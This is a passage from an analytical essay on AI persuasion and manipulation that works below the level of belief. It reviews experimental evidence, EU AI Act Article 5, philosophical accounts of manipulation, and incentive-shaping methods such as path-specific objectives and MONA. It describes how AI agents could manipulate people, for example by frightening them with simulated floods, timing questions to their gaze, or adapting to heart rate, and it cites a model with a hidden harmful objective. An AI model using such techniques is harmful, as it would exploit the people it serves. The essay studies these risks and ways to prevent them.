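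On this account, the adversary changed a standing tendency and did not have to influence each choice separately. A dispositionalist might see this tendency as only part of a belief that the option is better. George and colleagues could also predict from people's earlier behaviour who would be susceptible. The 36% who resisted had been almost indifferent between the options. An agent with this information could concentrate on the people it was most likely to influence.

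Unlike these adversaries, today's chatbots learn from human writing, which is full of talk about beliefs, and they can say what Mara probably thinks about her policy. But developers can also give them other inputs. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that argued with 24 people and adapted to their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers didn't tell the participants about the sensing until just before the third of their four conversations. A chatbot that learned which replies worked best at which heart rates would be using a mechanistic model, even if it could also talk about beliefs.

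### Accurate information is permitted too

The remaining premise, that permitted inputs work about as well as forbidden ones, is empirical. Much of the best evidence on AI persuasion concerns politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

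The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had been practising against the AI. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

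Other experiments also suggest that persuasion depends mostly on facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of a chatbot that talked people out of conspiracy theories. The effect weakened sharply only when the chatbot was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message written by one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, points out that the models in that research became more persuasive when they used more facts, whereas tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. A detailed model of the individual may therefore help less in political argument than it did in the game with two squares.

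These results don't refute the premise, but they reveal a missing step. The argument works only if sub-belief influence is more effective than accurate information, and that isn't among its premises. Accurate claims are also permitted inputs, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An agent might therefore lose little by giving up falsehoods and have no need to frighten or distract anyone.

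The experiments don't show that it works worse, either. The researchers told the AI systems to rely on information, so they did not compare information with fear, timing or curiosity. In most of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, but telling stories is a milder technique than simulating a flood.

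A large amount of information may also influence people in ways that have little to do with its content. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong, and that long, rapid replies may give them less chance to think of objections. An adviser who overwhelmed Mara with 37 true statements about pipes could be exploiting her fatigue as much as informing her.

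### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested influence that people had not agreed to. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

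Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. Someone in the middle of a group would end up above about 51% of it after the covert argument and above about 64% after the open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, the covert argument had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21.

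This is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly change its users' politics during ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about sub-belief influence, because the covert chatbot hid its aim but still tried to change people's minds by giving them reasons, as an open persuader does. The experiment did not test influence through fear, habit or the timing of a question.

Besides secrecy, the two conditions differed in how the policy came up. The open conversation was about the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to raise it, which many people may seldom have done. The effect could therefore be small because the chatbot argued little, rather than because it hid its purpose.

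Experiments that vary only what people know about a chatbot's purpose suggest that hiding that purpose does not weaken persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing people a card that disclosed a chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect, but that chatbot was arguing against conspiracy theories, and the warning may have revealed less than the card did.

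### From the laboratory to the adviser's desk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, similarly distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. Researchers who pay people to read a chatbot's replies have already ensured that they receive the message. Simon regards getting attention as the harder part of persuasion. He reports that Chen and colleagues estimate a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional campaigning, but not dramatically so.

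Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI was changing minds outside experiments and found none. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns that experimented with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters. We would also expect no visible effects if people seldom noticed the influence, as with the writing assistants whose bias most users missed. But Velez and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups, which can reveal influence that people don't notice, and still found almost nothing.

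Mara's adviser already has her attention, because Mara came to the desk to talk about her policy. The same is true of a companion app whose user is saying goodbye, or a shopping assistant whose user has asked what to buy. In such cases the topic always comes up, and the person is about to do something that matters to the agent.

The adviser doesn't need a lasting effect either. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop would be a problem for a political campaign a year before an election, but an insurer needs Mara to be frightened only until she signs.

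### Actions are not attitudes

Research on behaviour supports the premise more than research on opinions does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on opinions. Summarising earlier work, Hackenburg and colleagues say that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at producing political action. The best way to get Mara to sign may therefore differ from the best way to change her opinion of insurance.

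They tested one kind of action themselves, giving to charity. After a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, which is an appeal to belief. But participants also rated it higher than the fundraisers for stirring their emotions, making them anticipate regret and helping them plan what to do. These ratings can't show which influence raised donations, because people who have been convinced may rate everything about a conversation more highly.

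Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans to study household spending. They gave some participants information about past inflation, some a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant, some both and some neither. The assistant generally advised people to spend less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations influenced their planned and actual spending, but had little effect on their uncertainty, their understanding of economic concepts or their explanations of inflation.

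So the assistant changed what people did without much changing their views of the economy. This isn't clearly influence below the level of belief, because some of them presumably came to believe that they ought to spend less. That belief was true if the advice was good. But if the advice was bad and the assistant's operator knew it, a ban on causing false beliefs would apply to the advice, even though every statement about inflation was correct.

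The clearest evidence for the premise comes from smaller decisions. In the companion-app experiment, a remark that made people curious kept them talking longer than a false claim did. Many other sub-belief methods, such as controlling where people look or changing their implicit associations, are weak, but the premise is only that some permitted inputs work about as well as forbidden ones. This seems to be true for short, immediate decisions.

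### When the facts are against the agent

An agent has most reason to influence people below the level of belief when accurate information would defeat its purpose. The conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can obey a ban on creating false beliefs and still persuade almost as well when the evidence supports its position. If the evidence is against it, the chatbot has to mislead people with true statements, give up or find some other kind of influence.

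The argument therefore also needs the premise that no honest reason available to the agent would work as well as influencing something other than belief. This premise is often false in politics, where both sides usually have true things to say and facts seem to persuade people best. It is more likely to be true when someone is selling a product the customer would be better off without.

The original premises hold in a more limited form. The premise about bans is true of agents that follow only the letter of a rule, and developers can't assume they have avoided building such agents. The premise about mechanistic models is also true, but people find these methods without such models, and an agent that had only mechanistic models could not obey the ban. Some evidence supports the premise about effectiveness for immediate actions, but very little supports it for lasting political opinions.

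Mara's case meets all the conditions. The adviser wants only the renewal, Mara is about to decide, and the 1% figure is a reason not to renew. If the real probability were 3%, a clear explanation might persuade 75% of clients like her. The adviser in the table would then explain the figures accurately and not use the headset, whether or not there was a ban.

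## Rules that would cover influence below belief

On Gendler's theory of alief, a ban on causing false beliefs doesn't stop the adviser from using the headset. Preventing this would require adding rules to the ban or replacing it with a broader one, while still allowing honest advisers, teachers and film directors to do their jobs. There are six main kinds of rule.

### Adding specific rules to the ban

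A cautious drafter would keep the ban and list other things agents may not do. Mara's adviser, for example, might also have to show clients a fair selection of the evidence, and might be forbidden to use a client's eye movements, pulse or other bodily signals to decide when to ask for a decision.

Regulators can check rules like these fairly easily. A general ban on manipulation is harder to apply, because charity appeals, advertisements and wedding speeches work partly on people's feelings, and honest people would have to guess which ones a regulator would object to.

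European law already contains many specific rules, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) mention several. Broadcasters may not use subliminal advertising, and online platforms may not design their pages to mislead or coerce users. Insurance sellers must act honestly, fairly and professionally, in their customers' best interests. This duty might protect Mara better than any rule about her mind. If paying 400 for cover worth 200 is a bad deal for her, a seller with this duty should not push it on her by any method.

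The weakness of a list is that it covers only the methods its drafters thought of. Someone who had listed the companion apps' cruder tactics, such as pretending to grab the user's arm, would have missed the remark about having one more thing to say, which worked better. An agent that searches for whatever works will keep finding methods not on the list.

But an incomplete list can still remove most of the incentive to manipulate, if the methods it misses are hardly more effective than honesty. In the invented figures given earlier, once the rules forbid the lie and the headset, the adviser gains only four percentage points by using the photograph instead of explaining.

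### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

A broader rule, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, prohibits AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

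The first draft, from April 2021, covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm, so Mara's lost money would not have counted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes later amendments that added manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm, and cases where the distortion is an effect of the system but not its aim.

The final article applies only if four conditions hold. The simplest is that someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. This covers an AI adviser but not a human adviser with an ordinary headset.

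The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Act defines none of these terms, but the European Commission interprets them broadly. Its examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, in which a system draws people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. Its examples of manipulative techniques include background sounds or images that make people anxious. The headset would probably meet this condition, and the photograph might. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The Commission points out that a system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because the people whose feedback trains it rate them highly.

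The technique must also materially distort behaviour, or aim to. This means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Mara has all this information because the adviser told her what the headset was for, but panic can impair her ability to use it. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, also covers influences that people notice but cannot control or resist.

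Weak influences are unlikely to meet this condition, since the Commission excludes minor ones. In the invented figures, 60 of every 100 clients sign after the headset and 20 would have signed after a clear explanation, so at least 40 of the 60 signed because of the headset. But when researchers showed people one option for longer, its share of choices rose only from 50% to 54.1%, so as few as one in 13 of the people who chose it may have done so because they saw it for longer.

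The remaining condition, significant harm, excludes most of the influences described so far. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it need only be reasonably likely. To judge whether it is significant, the Commission considers its severity and duration, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Mara loses 200 on average, which probably isn't enough. If the adviser did the same to 100,000 clients, they would lose 20 million in total, but the Commission holds that the effect on each individual should be significant. The prohibition might therefore not cover a system that takes a little from each of many people.

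There are good reasons for requiring harm. The Commission's examples of permitted systems include a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking and a music service that detects listeners' moods and picks songs to match. Without the harm condition, legislators would have to ban such systems or write exceptions for them. The Commission also considers consent, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely agree. The same reasoning would clear the owners of the glass walkway and the director of the horror film, who, on some theories of fear, violate the false-belief ban.

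Consumer law does not require significant harm. It applies when an unfair commercial practice is likely to make the average consumer make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the decision. Mara may therefore have more protection as a customer than as someone talking to an AI system. Consumer law gives less help to a voter whose chatbot is working for a political campaign.

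### What "subliminal" should mean

Psychologists usually call a stimulus subliminal if people do not notice it but it still affects what they do. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) describes a car whose seat and seatbelt vibrated to tell the driver how much energy the car was using. Drivers became more economical, including those who said they had not noticed the vibrations. In the hypothetical case that accompanied the Commission's first proposal, an inaudible sound keeps a lorry driver at the wheel for longer than is safe.

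Bermúdez and colleagues think this narrow definition would leave out most of the worrying uses of AI. The effects of unnoticed stimuli are weak and very brief. A regulator would also struggle to decide what counts, because one person may see a flash that another misses, or that the same person would miss when tired. Zhong, O’Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, report that some researchers wanted to remove subliminal techniques from the Act. They suggest that AI could make such stimuli more effective by adjusting the length of each flash for each person, but they found no concrete evidence that any system had yet manipulated people in this way.

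Bermúdez and colleagues propose a broad definition, on which a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs. One of their examples is a message Uber showed drivers who were about to stop work, telling them they were $6 short of earning $40. The drivers could read the message, but they may not have realised that an arbitrary target made stopping feel like a loss. The enlarged pupils in Hess's photograph would count too, for the same reason. The Commission's guidelines use wording similar to this definition.

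Few people know exactly how a good argument or a warm voice affects them, so the broad definition seems to cover most persuasion. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that a technique counts as subliminal only if it predictably produces this unawareness, and that the Act prohibits subliminal techniques only when they distort behaviour harmfully. If legislators dropped the harm condition to protect people like Mara, they would need a narrower definition of "subliminal" to protect ordinary speakers.

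### Forbidding faulty states of mind

The philosopher Robert Noggle offers a way to cover beliefs and other mental states with one rule. In 1996, he compared people's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that someone else can adjust. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should fit the evidence, desires should fit the person's reasons, and emotions should fit their objects. Attention can be treated the same way, since it should go to what matters for the decision. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting, so the rule would be "do not try to put anyone into a faulty state of mind".

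This rule explains what the lie, the headset and the photograph have in common. The lie gives Mara a belief that doesn't fit the evidence, the headset gives her more fear than a 1% risk deserves, and the photograph keeps her attention on the size of the loss rather than its probability. The rule also covers the shift in her credence from 1% to 3%, because credences should fit the evidence. Unlike the rule against making credences less accurate, it covers feelings.

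Applying the rule requires a standard for every kind of state, and people disagree about most of these standards. One possible standard for Mara's fear is that she should be just afraid enough to pay a fair price for cover. But someone who hates uncertainty may reasonably pay 300 for the same cover that someone else would buy for 200, so the right amount of fear isn't the same for everyone.

Noggle avoids part of this problem by using the influencer's own view of what is ideal. Someone who frightens Mara because they sincerely think terror is the right response to a burst pipe is mistaken but not manipulative, just as someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is not lying. This is a sensible way to judge whether a person is to blame, but a risky rule for an AI system, because training that rewards renewals might lead the system to treat terror as the right response too. Evans and colleagues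 saw the same problem in honesty rules that depend on what a system believes.

### Forbidding influence that goes round reasoning

Many people would object that the headset doesn't give Mara a reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A rule based on this idea would forbid agents from bypassing anyone's reasoning.

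Taken literally, a rule against every influence that passes through a process people cannot report would forbid talking, even to give a clear explanation. Mara understands the adviser's sentences using grammatical rules she cannot state, and judges how far away the adviser is using visual processes she knows nothing about. Reasoning also relies on hidden processes, and the basketball experts did worse when they had to spell out their reasoning.

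A better version would ask whether people can still correct the result. Bermúdez and colleagues observe that people often act on habits, feelings and intuitions they have never examined, and can still be in charge of what they do if they can notice when an action conflicts with their values and try to change course. A driver who learns what Uber's target is for can decide to go home. Participants in the gaze-timing experiments couldn't correct the result because they didn't know anything was happening.

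It remains unclear how able someone must be to correct the result. Mara could have put the form down and waited for her heart to slow, and some clients would. The philosopher Moti Gorin also argues that manipulators can leave people's reasoning intact. An adviser who shows Mara carefully chosen records of claims relies on her to reason well from them. A ban on bypassing reasoning would therefore miss most lies and most misleading uses of true statements.

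Gorin suggests that manipulators deliberately use influence that doesn't track reasons. Suppose Mara's risk were one in a million. A clear explanation would persuade her to let the policy lapse, but the simulated flood would be just as frightening. The headset's effect doesn't depend on whether renewing is a good idea, which is why an adviser who wants renewals whatever the risk would choose it. By this standard, a true story about a neighbour's flood can be acceptable if the adviser tells it only to people whose risk is high.

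### Allowing only influence that survives disclosure

Another test is whether an agent could tell people what it was doing without losing the effect. Thaler and Sunstein adapted a related principle from the philosopher John Rawls for governments that use nudges, small changes in how they present options. They proposed that a government should not adopt a policy that it could not or would not defend in public.

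In the courtroom example, the judge knows why the prosecutor chose his test, and it works anyway. But if Mara's adviser said, "I picked these hundred houses because they include half of all the losses," her credence would go back to about 1%.

Whether disclosure protects people depends on how it is done. In an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a language model that had a harmful hidden objective. For some, the interface identified the model's manipulative tactics during the conversation, explained how they might work and revealed the incentive behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than the beliefs of people who received no disclosures.

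Warnings about the biased writing assistant, by contrast, had not reduced its effect. They came before or after people wrote, whereas Smith and colleagues' interface commented on the conversation as it happened. The timing may explain why the interface worked better, although people who learn that an adviser has a harmful aim also have a good reason to reject anything it suggests. In interviews with 12 people about an early version, labels attached to particular messages helped most. One participant had felt pushed by the model without knowing how. Participants rarely used a more detailed panel beside the conversation, and some found the panel overwhelming.

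Disclosure can also backfire. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with the help of advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Smith and colleagues mention other research in which people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted, or recognised manipulation without changing what they did.

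An influence passes the test when disclosure fails to protect people from it, so influences that are harder to resist pass more easily. The test would therefore allow an agent to use the biased writing assistant, and perhaps the headset.

The test also rules out some harmless secrets. A company that sends its staff fake phishing emails to teach them about fraud cannot announce each one in advance. The Commission gives this kind of training as an example of manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm.

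The rule could be repaired by testing whether people would object to the influence if they knew about it, instead of whether it would still work. The woman who set her own watch fast has no objection. Mara probably would object if she learned that the headset triples the number of people who renew. But the agent would have to ask what she thinks before influencing her. If it asked afterwards, it might first persuade her to value peace of mind more, as the insurer's website did, and then report truthfully that she was content.

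### Agents that do not plan through people's minds

A developer could try to remove an agent's reason for using certain influences, instead of telling it which ones to avoid. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world "delicate" if the agent should not use it as a means to an end. A person's emotions or political opinions might be examples.

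The method starts with a causal diagram of how the agent's actions affect its reward. Suppose the headset makes Mara afraid, and the fear makes her sign. The developer marks her fear as delicate. In training, the agent is rewarded only for effects that do not pass through her fear. The developer therefore has to estimate how likely she would be to sign if her fear had stayed at the level a harmless default action would have produced.

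Here are the invented figures again, with a clear explanation as the default. The calculation rests on the assumption that the headset works only through fear, the photograph only through attention and the lie only through belief.

| What the adviser does | Actual chance of renewal | Score if fear is delicate | Score if fear and attention are delicate | Score if her whole mind is delicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
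| Tells her that the probability is 5% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Shows her the flood in the headset | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Leaves the photograph on the desk | 24% | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| Explains the figures clearly | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Marking fear as delicate removes the adviser's reason to use the headset, but the adviser still has a reason to lie, so the ban on false beliefs is still needed. If fear and attention are both marked as delicate and lying is forbidden, the adviser gains nothing by choosing the headset or the photograph over a clear explanation.

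The adviser gains nothing by choosing the explanation either. The method removes the incentive to frighten Mara, but does not stop the adviser from frightening her as a side effect. If the headset's maker paid a small fee for each use, the adviser would go back to using the headset. A developer who cares about Mara's fear for its own sake would need to add a penalty for causing it.

Marking Mara's whole mind as delicate goes too far, because everything an adviser can do for her, including helping her understand the figures, works through her mind. An agent with no reason to affect it would have no reason to explain anything. The developer therefore has to decide which mental states the agent may work through, which would require an account of good and bad influence, such as Noggle's.

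Later work has not solved this problem. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. Each one either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. MONA, a method that Farquhar and other colleagues published in 2025, trains an agent to consider only the immediate reward for its next step. Part of that reward comes from an overseer who judges whether the step seems wise in the long run. An adviser trained this way would earn approval for a good explanation but no reward for the renewal that might follow. But if the overseer saw nothing wrong with the photograph, the adviser could still learn to use it.

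### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies mostly combine these ideas. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, its model, Claude, should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If it would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. The constitution also counts false impressions created by true statements or selective framing as deception. Some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit the constitution.

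The requirement that emotional appeals be accurate and relevant resembles Noggle's rule. A flood is relevant to Mara's decision, but an appeal that makes a 1% risk feel like a present emergency is inaccurate. An influence fails the disclosure test if Claude would be uncomfortable revealing it, even if it would still work once revealed. This makes it harder for an irresistible influence to pass, provided that Claude is uncomfortable about the right things.

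In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including honesty and transparency as well as human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

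*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if the user had already decided against sending it. By the same reasoning, an adviser could not justify the headset by predicting that Mara would later be glad of the cover.

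In the previous version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said it would not allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that this set of principles, which OpenAI calls red lines, is unchanged. The commitment limits what customers may do with the models as well as how the models behave in conversation. But the Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it.

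### Six rules and six cases

The table below applies each kind of rule to six of the earlier cases, assuming an AI system does the influencing. The specific rules are the two suggested for Mara's adviser. The rule about reasoning is the version that depends on whether people can correct the result, and the rule about disclosure is the original one, which depends on whether the influence would still work if disclosed. In the last column, the person's whole mind counts as delicate.

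| Case | False-belief ban plus two specific rules | Article 5(1)(a) | No faulty states | No going round reasoning | Must survive disclosure | No planning through minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked records raise Mara's credence to 3% | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Prosecutor's test secures more convictions | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
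| Gaze timing influences a moral choice | Forbids | Permits | Unclear | Forbids | Probably forbids | Forbids |
| A watch runs five minutes fast at its owner's request | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Enlarged pupils in a brochure win a renewal | Permits | Permits | Probably forbids | Forbids | Unclear | Forbids |
| Biased autocomplete shifts a writer's attitude | Permits, unless it causes a false belief | Permits | Depends on the operator's own view | Unclear | Permits | Forbids, if the system aims to shift attitudes |

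Article 5(1)(a) permits everything in the table, mostly because the harm is too small. The prosecutor's test does serious harm to the innocent people convicted because of it, but it is permitted because the judge understands it fully and nobody has manipulated or deceived her. The article would prohibit several of the same techniques if they persuaded people to take out ruinous loans.

By contrast, the rule against planning through minds forbids even the fast watch that its owner asked for. A developer could relax the rule by treating only some mental states as delicate, but what it forbids would then depend on which states the developer chose.

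The rule against faulty states has trouble covering gaze timing because the computer only chooses when people have to answer, without changing where they look or what they feel. By Noggle's standard, an autocomplete operator isn't manipulating anyone if they sincerely hold the view that the suggestions favour, even though the writers don't notice the influence.

None of the first five rules forbids the prosecutor's test, which seems right if the rules are meant to protect the judge. The test harms the innocent defendants rather than the judge. Protecting them requires a rule about how prosecutors gather evidence, because no rule about the judge's mind is likely to protect them.

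### Applying the rules without a concept of belief

An agent with a purely mechanistic model of people can't follow the false-belief ban without help, but it could follow some of the other rules more easily.

The specific rule about bodily signals is the simplest, because developers can enforce it by not giving the agent those signals, even if the agent doesn't understand the rule. Fair selection of evidence is harder to enforce, but a program can check whether the records shown to Mara contain the same share of losses as the full set, without any information about her mind.

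The agent could also apply the disclosure test by predicting what Mara will do after seeing the headset and what she will do if the agent also tells her what the headset is for. If the predictions match, the influence passes. But the agent needs data on how people respond to disclosures, and a poor model of those responses could give the wrong answer. It might also be a mistake to trust the test most when the predictions match, because influences that work equally well after disclosure are the ones people find hardest to resist.

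Gorin's idea about tracking reasons suggests a similar calculation. The agent could predict how many clients would renew after using the headset if the real risk were 1%, and again if it were 3%. If the headset works equally well at both levels, its effect doesn't depend on the size of the risk, which should matter. Someone would have to tell the agent that the probability of a loss is relevant, unlike the colour of the form.

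For Article 5(1)(a), the agent could estimate whether someone would have decided differently without its influence, and how much money they might lose. It would need some other way to judge whether the decision was informed. The rule against faulty states is even harder to apply. An agent that can accurately predict Mara's heart rate may still be unable to judge how frightened a 1% risk ought to make her.

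A ban on planning through minds seems well suited to a mechanistic model, because the agent can treat certain variables as delicate without knowing what they stand for. In Dezfouli and colleagues' game, if a developer marked every number in the network's summary of a player as delicate, the adversary would lose most of its incentive to steer players. But a tutor built the same way could not plan to teach its students anything. To let the tutor explain things but not frighten people, the developer would need to know which numbers, if any, stood for understanding and which for fear.
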